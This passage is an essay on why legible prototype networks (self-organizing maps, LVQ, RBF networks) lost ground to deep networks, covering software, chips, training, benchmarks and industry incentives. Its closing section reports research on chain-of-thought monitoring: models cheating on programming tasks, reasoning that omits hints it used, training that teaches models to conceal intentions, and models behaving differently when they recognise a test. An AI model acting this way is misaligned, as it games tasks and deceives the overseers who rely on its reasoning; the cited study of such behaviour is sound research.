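Hardware that suits a method is little use until someone writes good software for it. TensorFlow, Google's free package for neural networks, appeared in 2015. Five years later, *GPU-based Self-Organizing Maps for Post-Labeled Few-Shot Unsupervised Learning* (2020) reported no known efficient implementation of self-organizing maps in TensorFlow and presented one that ran about 100 times as fast on a GPU as on a single CPU core.

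*A Feature-Major Codebook for Memory-Efficient Sparse-Binary Self-Organizing Maps* (Amos, 2026) shows how much faster these maps could still be trained. One GPU trained a map of 4,096 nodes on 29.9 million medical articles in about 72 seconds. A larger chip trained a map of 1,048,576 nodes in under ten hours, whereas Kohonen's group had needed six weeks for its slightly smaller map of patents. Much of the gain came from changing how the prototypes were stored in memory. Grouping their values by feature instead of by prototype made the search for the winning prototype 4.5 to 8.5 times as fast. An earlier GPU program from the same research group took 82 times as long per pass through the data on a map of 16,384 nodes.

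After the matrix multiplication, the program still has to choose the winner by finding the lowest score for each input, which can be slow. In a version that Amos built from Nvidia's library, with 65,536 nodes, the multiplication took 15 seconds and finding the winners took 47. Better code removed most of that delay, which came from storing a huge table of scores and reading it back inefficiently. Moving the prototypes can also be slow, since updates from many inputs may change the same one at once. *Flash-KMeans* (2026) solves both problems for k-means clustering, the usual way to place RBF centres. It uses the same mathematics as the best earlier programs and runs up to 17.9 times as fast.

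Prototype methods were therefore held back by neglected software. But programmers mostly speed up what people already use, so the neglect may be as much a result of the decline as a cause. The neglect also matters little at the problem sizes where these designs lost. Comparing all 60,000 MNIST training digits with 1,000 centres takes 47 billion multiplications, which Amos's GPU could do in about a tenth of a second at 1 per cent of its peak speed. Better code would not have lowered the RBF network's 3.6 per cent error.

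Fast chips may also have hurt the prototype designs by making their training speed less valuable. LVQ2 moves at most two prototypes for each example, while backpropagation changes nearly every weight. This difference saves a lot of time on a computer that does one thing at a time, but much less on a GPU, which can change thousands of weights at once. Few people will accept more errors to shorten a training run that already takes only minutes.

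### Sparse weights and the market for chips

Hooker's argument applies best to networks with sparse weights. A GPU is fast when neighbouring processors read neighbouring numbers. If most weights are zero, skipping them means jumping around in memory, which can take longer than multiplying by the zeros. Wittek and colleagues had a similar problem with sparse data and left that part of their program on the CPU. Thirteen years later, Amos got sparse data to run well on a GPU, but that program still stores its prototypes as dense lists of numbers.

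In 2020 Hooker expected the next few generations of chips to support sparse weights. Nvidia's A100 chip, released that year, could skip zeros, but only in a fixed pattern of two zeros in every four weights. OpenAI's transformers were far sparser, and their zeros followed no fixed pattern. Different chips might make such models considerably more efficient, though nobody knows by how much.

Hooker puts the cost of developing a new chip at $30 million to $80 million over two to three years, and says the investment pays off only if people use the chip for more than three years. Companies therefore design chips for networks that already have a market. In an essay for SIGARCH, a society of computer architects, Amir Yazdanbakhsh and Jan Wassenberg of Google DeepMind describe the resulting loop, in which chips favour certain methods, those methods spread, and companies build still more specialised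 chips for them. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) cautions that the hardware lottery made some ideas cheap and convenient but did not prove that the losing ideas were better.

### Training a network around 1990

Ease of training is harder to compare than speed, because each design needed a different kind of care.

| Design | Starting point | What could go wrong | Main choices | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
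| Self-organizing map | Random prototypes, often with several restarts | A twisted or poorly fitting map | Grid, neighbourhood, learning rate | Fairly short |
| LVQ | Training examples or cluster averages | Prototypes stuck among another class, or drifting away | Prototypes per class, learning rate, window, when to stop | Often long |
| RBF network, two stages | Training examples | Poor clusters | Number of centres, width | Short |
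| MLP | Small random weights | Local minima, units that stop learning | Layers, units, step size, when to stop | Often long |

A prototype network can start from real examples, so its first outputs are already reasonable. An MLP has no such starting point. If its two hidden units for the pump began with identical weights, backpropagation would always change both in the same way, and the network could do no better than one with a single hidden unit, which can't solve the problem. Random weights prevent this, but they mustn't be too large, because large weights can give a logistic unit a large total input. When that total is 10, the unit's slope is only 0.00005, so backpropagation hardly changes its weights.

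The RBF network was the easiest of the four to train, since only its clustering stage depended on the starting point, but the width of its units still had to be chosen carefully. In *A Comparative Study of the Practical Characteristics*, Ng and Lippmann avoided searching for a good width by giving each centre several units, the widest about 30 times as wide as the narrowest. This made the network larger, so it took more time and memory.

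### Choosing by practical cost

Lee and Lippmann measured such requirements in 1989 on two artificial problems and two speech problems. The vowel problem used recordings of 67 speakers, with 338 vowels for training and 330 for testing. In the digit problem, each classifier learned seven spoken digits from 70 recordings of one speaker. They tested eight classifiers on all four problems, and only three of the 32 error rates differed substantially from the average for their problem.

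The practical differences were far larger, with training times varying by orders of magnitude. The nearest-neighbour classifier trained fastest because it simply stores every example, but it used the most memory and was among the slowest at classifying. LVQ and backpropagation were often the slowest to train and were also hard to update with new data. The hypersphere classifier, a legible design that covers each class with balls centred on stored examples, offered one of the best compromises between training time and memory.

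Lee and Lippmann also tried three ways of speeding up backpropagation. One often shrank its steps so quickly that it stopped learning too early. Another worked on simple problems but almost always got stuck in a local minimum on the speech problems. The third gave every weight its own step size. It was no faster than ordinary backpropagation with a well-chosen step size, but the user didn't have to choose one. Adam, a popular training method from 2014, also adjusts the step size for each weight separately.

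They concluded that engineers should often choose a classifier based more on its practical requirements than on its error rate. Ng and Lippmann gave the same advice after testing seven more classifiers. In their tests, RBF networks had low error rates and trained much faster than backpropagation had in the earlier study. An engineer who followed this advice in 1990 would often have picked an RBF network over an MLP.

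The advice was sound for problems of that size, but such small tests can't reveal small differences. If a classifier gets 20 per cent of 330 vowels wrong, chance can easily shift the result up or down by two percentage points. Lee and Lippmann also limited their conclusion to classifiers that were powerful enough for the problem and had enough data, and noted that parallel computers would change the computing requirements. By 2012 computers had changed, and AlexNet's lead of almost ten percentage points outweighed any saving in training time.

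### How deep networks became easier to train

Better starting weights removed one obstacle. Suppose every unit in a deep network has 100 inputs, and ignore the S-shaped function. If the starting weights have a standard deviation of 0.05, each layer halves the typical size of the signal, leaving about a thousandth after ten layers. With a standard deviation of 0.2, the signal doubles at each layer and grows about a thousandfold, while with 0.1 it stays the same size. In general, the standard deviation that keeps the signal the same size is 1/√n for n inputs. Xavier Glorot and Yoshua Bengio published a rule of this kind in 2010 that also accounted for the error signal travelling backwards. In 2015 Kaiming He and colleagues raised the value to √(2/n) for units that use max(0, z), because that function removes about half of the signal.

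These units, called rectified linear units, also keep the error signal from fading, as they did in AlexNet. With a million training examples, an engineer can start with a large network and worry less about its exact size. Lee and Lippmann had 70, so they had to match each classifier's size carefully to the problem, because one that was slightly too large would fit accidents of the data.

Automatic differentiation saved the most human effort. In 1990 an engineer who changed a network's design usually had to work out new gradient formulas by hand and program them. Packages such as TensorFlow contain a rule for the derivative of each basic operation. They record the operations a program performs, then apply the rules in reverse order, so the engineer only has to write the forward calculation. *Learning to Play* (2026) credits the rise of deep learning to better algorithms, large labelled datasets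 and GPUs, and suggests free, high-quality software as a possible fourth cause.

Legible networks could use this software too. Generalized LVQ has a smooth objective, so automatic differentiation works on it without special effort, and designs like ProtoPNet depend on automatic differentiation. The standard self-organizing map gains much less because it has no objective to differentiate.

### Easy training and room to grow

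A method that is easy to train on a small problem can become hard to train on a large one. An RBF network's output weights are found in a single calculation, but the work grows with the number of examples times the square of the number of centres, so a hundred times as many centres take 10,000 times as much work. Training an SVM with a Gaussian kernel depends on the similarity between every pair of training examples. For ImageNet's 1.2 million photographs, a full table of these similarities has 1.44 trillion entries and would fill almost six terabytes, while each of AlexNet's graphics cards had three gigabytes. Programs can avoid storing the whole table, but they must then recompute large parts of it. With backpropagation, the work for each example grows only in proportion to the number of connections.

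Extra data also helps some methods much more than others. Under the statistical limits that Poggio and Girosi used, a method that assumes only modest smoothness needs 8 times as many examples to halve its error when it has two inputs, and 128 times as many when it has ten. Convolutional networks avoid this limit on images because they share weights across positions.

The computer scientist Rich Sutton has argued that methods that make the best use of growing computation win in the end. Yazdanbakhsh and Wassenberg present this as the main reply to Hooker, because it implies deep networks won fairly. But researchers tested how well methods scale on chips that suited matrix multiplication, so the test was not entirely neutral. The bias against prototype networks was probably small, because their main calculation is also a matrix multiplication.

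Amos's maps are a rare test of how a prototype design scales on such chips. Each doubling of the number of nodes roughly doubled the computation and cut the error on new articles by about 4 per cent, with no sign of levelling off at a million nodes. Guide Labs' ordinary language models improved at about the same rate for each doubling of computation, but the two errors measure different things. A language model's error falls as it gets better at predicting text, using features it learns for itself. The map's error is the distance between an article and its nearest prototype, and the map describes each article only by the subject headings that the US National Library of Medicine has assigned to it. More nodes sort the articles more finely by those headings but can't add information that the headings leave out.

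## What benchmarks and incentives explain

Legible networks mostly lost contests judged on accuracy. Accuracy on shared test data became the field's main measure of progress only from the late 1980s, as the first papers on RBF networks were appearing. One reason was that a US military agency wanted to know what its funding was achieving.

### DARPA's speech competitions

For decades DARPA gave leading AI laboratories large grants without a reliable way to judge the results. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024) quotes a history of one DARPA program in which, when grant holders gave presentations, managers relied on clues such as "atmosphere, body language, perspiration, and nervousness".

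Speech recognition had an especially poor reputation. In 1969 John Pierce of Bell Labs had compared its appeal to funders with the appeal of schemes for turning water into gasoline. In 1985 Allen Sears, a DARPA program manager with a small budget, proposed a competition. Every team would work on the same task, and DARPA would score their systems on recordings they had not seen. The most accurate system would win the grant, but all the teams would have to share their methods. This arrangement became known as the common task framework, and informally as benchmarking.

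Charles Wayne, who had come to DARPA from the National Security Agency, organised the first contest in 1987. A team from Carnegie Mellon University entered a system of hand-written rules, and the company BBN entered a hidden Markov model, which had learned from data. Neither was a neural network. The Markov model won narrowly that year and decisively the next, when five more teams joined. According to John Makhoul, who helped to build BBN's model, linguists had dismissed such models as "dumb engineering".

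Freiesleben and Zezulka trace the idea back to the 1959 thesis of Bill Highleyman, who mailed a set of handwritten characters to other researchers. DARPA had the money to make it the norm. Wayne wrote in *A Snapshot of Two DARPA Speech and Natural Language Programs* that both programs emphasized "objective performance evaluation". A similar series of contests in extracting facts from written messages had grown from 6 participating sites to 17 by 1993. Information retrieval and computer vision followed, and conferences began to run contests without DARPA. Eventually, publishing at the leading machine learning conferences nearly required a record score.

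### Why several methods survived until 2012

Koch and Peterson interviewed 45 people from universities, government and industry, and counted publications on five approaches to AI among 90,000 papers from 1993 to 2018. Papers on neural networks multiplied from 2013, while output on the other approaches stayed roughly level, so their share of the fast-growing field shrank.

By 2013, however, benchmarks had been in use for 25 years without narrowing the field like this. Decision trees, Bayesian networks and SVMs had each been popular for a time. Koch and Peterson attribute this to the methods' similar accuracy, which let researchers choose among them on other grounds. Many papers from those years included a learning curve, which shows how accuracy improves with the number of training examples and so makes it clear when a method needs few. Later papers mostly replaced it with a table showing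 the best score in bold.

If that is right, accuracy benchmarks lead researchers to abandon a legible method only when it is much less accurate than the alternative. This fits the history of LVQ, which was about as accurate as the time-delay network at recognizing Japanese consonants and declined for other reasons. The publication counts can't settle the LVQ case, because they start when speech researchers were already leaving the method.

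*The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, a later version of the study, describes benchmarking and deep learning as reinforcing each other. Benchmarks reward accuracy, which large networks achieve. Nobody can judge a network with 60 million weights by reading it, so reviewers have to rely more on its scores, which again favours large networks.

The evidence for the first half of this loop is strong, since the contest results and publication counts agree. The evidence for the second half is mainly what researchers have said. In a 2017 speech, for example, Ali Rahimi and Ben Recht compared deep learning to alchemy. Yann LeCun replied that sticking to methods with a good theory when others work better is like looking for lost keys under a street light because that is where you can see. The exchange shows that researchers disagreed about the value of understanding, but not that opacity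 weakened peer review. The number of new papers alone might have weakened it.

### A test that suits the winner

A benchmark also has to set how much data and computing power the models may use, and this choice can decide the ranking. Suppose a legible model has an error rate of 12 per cent after 1,000 training examples and 10 per cent after a million, while an opaque model's error rate falls from 25 per cent to 3 per cent. The legible model would rank first if the benchmark allowed 1,000 examples, but second if it allowed a million.

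*Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (Dotan and Milli, 2020) argues that when one type of model rises, the criteria for judging models change with it. Its main example is ImageNet. Jürgen Schmidhuber's team had already won four computer vision contests with deep networks between May 2011 and September 2012, but those wins affected the field far less than ImageNet did. Dotan and Milli think this was partly because of ImageNet's size. The 2010 edition had 1,461,406 images in 1,000 categories, while its better-established rival, PASCAL VOC, had 19,737 images in 20.

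When ImageNet appeared in 2009, sceptics asked why anyone would try to recognise thousands of kinds of object before recognising one kind well. After AlexNet's win, many researchers took the value of huge datasets for granted and began to use far more computing power. OpenAI estimated that the computation used in the most important training runs doubled every two years before 2012 and about every three and a half months afterwards.

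According to Dotan and Milli, anyone who ranks models under these conditions has already accepted deep learning's requirements. Someone who cared more about privacy, energy use or small laboratories might define progress differently. They add that even accuracy is not a neutral criterion, since US law forbids lenders to use race in their predictions even if doing so would improve accuracy.

This argument is right that people had to choose the contest's criteria, but it is less convincing as a claim that the contest was rigged. Nobody entered a deep network in ImageNet's first two years, so rival methods had a two-year head start on the large dataset, yet they fell far behind a deep network in the third. The opaque network also won at the task everyone had agreed on. The error rates don't show whether the field should have given legibility more weight.

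### The case for benchmarks

DARPA's contests settled a dispute over whether to use rules or statistics, which years of argument had failed to settle. ImageNet had a similar effect for neural networks. Reviewers who disliked neural networks could reject a paper, as LeCun had found, but they had much less influence on a contest with a fixed score. Benchmarks can therefore help an unpopular method survive, as well as exclude one.

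The gains in accuracy reflected more than practice on one test. In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Moritz Hardt calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning", because researchers constantly reused public test sets, against standard statistical advice, and the results held up anyway. Models' exact scores change from one dataset to another, but their ranking mostly stays the same. Researchers built ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web images, to differ from ImageNet as much as possible except in size. When they trained the main ImageNet-era networks on it from scratch, the ranking did not change. Those networks were all opaque, though, so the result doesn't show how a legible design would have ranked.

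Critics reply that benchmarks disadvantage designs that take a long time to become competitive. Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give the example of machine translation. Researchers were trying neural networks for it by 1997, but statistical systems performed better until the mid-2010s, when data, chips and training methods had improved enough. A new design has to beat rivals that engineers have spent years tuning, usually on its first attempt.

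Legible networks may have lost ground this way, but the argument is hard to test. As Lotfi and colleagues acknowledge, all their examples of neglected ideas eventually succeeded, and nobody can observe the ones that were never revisited. Some of those may have been worse than the ideas that replaced them.

### What a legibility benchmark would measure

Freiesleben and Zezulka list four parts of a benchmark: a prediction problem, a standard dataset with separate training and test examples, a scoring rule and a public ranking. For legibility, the first part is already difficult to define. An image of a 7 has the same correct label no matter who checks it, but Lotfi and colleagues argue that interpretability has no such ground truth in the task, so people must agree on what counts as success.

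They may overstate the difference, because a test of legibility can have right answers once someone has chosen a reader and a task. For instance, a tester could show an engineer the four pump prototypes and ask what the network will output for the reading (0.4, 0.4), to which the correct answer is "healthy." The task could also be finding a planted fault, correcting a wrong concept, or deciding when to overrule the model.

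Benchmarks can rank models in opposite orders depending on whether they test how well people predict a model's output or how well people catch its large mistakes. The simple model in the apartment-price experiments, for example, would do well on the first test and badly on the second.

Testing people is also slow. Suppose readers predict one model's output correctly 70 per cent of the time and another's 73 per cent. The tester needs about 1,800 answers for each model to make that difference twice its standard error. At 30 seconds per answer, that takes 15 hours per model. A developer comparing 100 versions of a design would need 1,500 hours, and could not keep using the same people, because they would learn the answers. A computer can score a new image classifier in minutes, which is one reason more than 15,000 papers have reported results on the small image dataset CIFAR-10.

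There are cheaper ways to evaluate interpretability than testing whether a person understands the model, but a high score on one may not mean that a person does. SAEBench, which Adam Karvonen and colleagues released in 2025, scores sparse autoencoders on eight measures, and they found that improvements on the usual proxies did not reliably make the autoencoders more useful. Another approach is to build a network whose workings are known in advance. DeepMind's Tracr, from 2023, turns a short program into the weights of a transformer, so a tester can check whether an interpretation method recovers the program. However, these networks are artificial and much simpler than the ones people want to understand.

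Another problem is that a legibility benchmark based on written explanations might mostly reward models that write well. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025), a review of about 100 critiques, cites evidence of a similar problem in AI safety benchmarks, where scores rise strongly with general ability.

Lack of funding only partly explains the missing standard. DARPA ran a program on explainable AI from 2017 to 2021, and its teams tested explanations on large numbers of people, but it produced no test that the rest of the field adopted. In 1987 the agency could count wrongly transcribed words, a crude measure that everyone understood, but nobody has found an equally simple measure of understanding.

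### What influential papers say they value

Researchers' own papers are the clearest evidence of their priorities. Abeba Birhane and colleagues read 100 highly cited papers published at two leading machine learning conferences in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019, and marked every passage that presented something as a strength of the work. Ninety-six papers presented performance as a strength, and efficiency, novelty and the ability to generalize were also common. Only 15 connected the work to a need in society.

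This documents what successful papers emphasized, not everything their authors cared about. A researcher who values legibility may not mention it because reviewers don't ask for it. Highly cited papers are also an unusual sample, since researchers often cite a paper because they used its method, and they are more likely to use methods that perform well.

### Computing power and company laboratories

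Companies now have most of the resources for large experiments. In 2023 Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson reported that industry's share of the largest AI models had risen from 11 per cent in 2010 to 96 per cent in 2021. Koch and Peterson estimate that in 2022 the US government spent more than $6 billion on AI research, while Google, Microsoft and Meta alone spent at least $20 billion. Influence over benchmarks is also concentrated. According to an AIhub interview about an earlier study by Koch and colleagues, about 12 institutions created the datasets that account for at least half of all dataset use in machine learning.

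This concentration plausibly hurt legible designs. An anonymous scientist at Apple told Koch and Peterson that adding data and computation is the path of least resistance because it guarantees an improvement, though perhaps a small one, while intellectual breakthroughs are unpredictable. *Position* (Diaz-Rodriguez, 2026) argues that reviewers treat size and complexity as signs of depth, which puts small groups at a disadvantage. *Should attention be all we need?* (Fishman and Hancox-Li, 2022) warns that uniting on the transformer makes alternatives harder to pursue and adds to the use of black boxes.

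But company laboratories have also produced much of the recent work on legibility, including the explainable boosting machine, SoLU and the weight-sparse transformers. University groups would have struggled to pay for some of these experiments. Industry's dominance probably limits which legible designs anyone tests at scale more than it limits interest in them.

### The price of staying with an old method

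The career penalty for unfashionable work is real but smaller than one would expect from a sudden revolution. Bao and colleagues scored, from 0 to 100, how closely researchers' new papers resembled their earlier ones. After 2013, a researcher who scored ten points higher ranked about 1.8 percentile points lower in citations but published about 0.28 more papers a year. The citation penalty was close to zero until 2015 and then grew. Differences in topic popularity explained about a fifth of the penalty.

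A stricter comparison weakens the result. When Bao and colleagues matched 926 pairs of researchers with similar records before 2013, the more persistent researchers ranked only about one percentile point lower in citations than their matches, a difference that chance could explain. They also published about 0.84 more papers a year. The comparison leaves out people who had stopped publishing at the two conferences studied, most of whom had been less productive beforehand.

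The study measured how closely researchers kept to their own past topics and methods, whether or not those were legible. Someone who had worked on deep networks since 2005 would count as persistent for continuing. The results therefore make it plausible that an LVQ specialist was at a disadvantage after 2013, but they don't measure that disadvantage.

### Product revenue

Small gains in accuracy can be worth a lot to a company with many customers. If an advertising system earns $50 billion a year and a better model raises that by 1 per cent, the company gains $500 million. To justify using a legible model instead, its engineers would have to show that legibility saves or earns as much, and the savings from avoided mistakes are hard to estimate.

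The documented part of this explanation is that developers use benchmark scores for marketing. Hardt notes that technology executives recite to shareholders their models' scores on MMLU, a test of 14,042 multiple-choice questions. Eriksson and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to get a high score on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Culture* (2026) concludes that the benchmarks developers highlight serve market positioning more than scientific measurement.

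None of this shows that customers would reject a legible product. There seem to be no public figures comparing sales of legible and opaque products of similar accuracy. Where the law requires reasons for a decision, as in US lending, companies sell systems they present as explainable. Demand therefore appears to depend partly on who bears the consequences of an unexplained decision.

### Readable reasoning as a by-product

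Companies quickly adopted one form of legibility, having models write out intermediate steps before answering, because it came with a large gain in accuracy. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues at Google prompted language models to do this by showing them a few worked examples. On a set of school mathematics problems, this raised the accuracy of Google's largest model from 18 to 57 per cent.

Writing out intermediate steps helps because a transformer does a fixed amount of computation for each token. To answer 17 × 24 directly, it has to compute 408 in one pass through its layers. If it first writes that 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 68, each part gets its own passes, and the model can read the partial results back when it adds them. Starting in 2024, OpenAI and other developers trained models to produce long stretches of such reasoning by rewarding correct final answers.

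The text a model writes as it reasons happens to be in a language people can read, which makes it useful for supervision. In 2025 Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI used one model to monitor another for cheating on programming tasks. The monitor caught far more cheating when it could read the other model's reasoning than when it saw only the actions.

Readable reasoning at best lets a person follow a single decision, and it leaves the network's units opaque. It can also have little effect on the answer, as with Qwen2.5, or leave out something that influenced it. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic added hints about the answer to questions and found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only about a quarter of the cases where it used one.

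Because nobody designed this legibility, commercial and technical pressures can erode it. In 2026 developers have reasons to shorten the text, since every token costs money, and to hide or summarise it so that competitors can't train on it. Baker and colleagues found that penalising suspicious-looking reasoning during training can teach a model to conceal its intentions. A model may also write differently when it recognises a test. Some researchers are building models that pass lists of numbers from one step to the next instead of words. If those models turn out to be more accurate, a benchmark that scores only final answers will rank them first.
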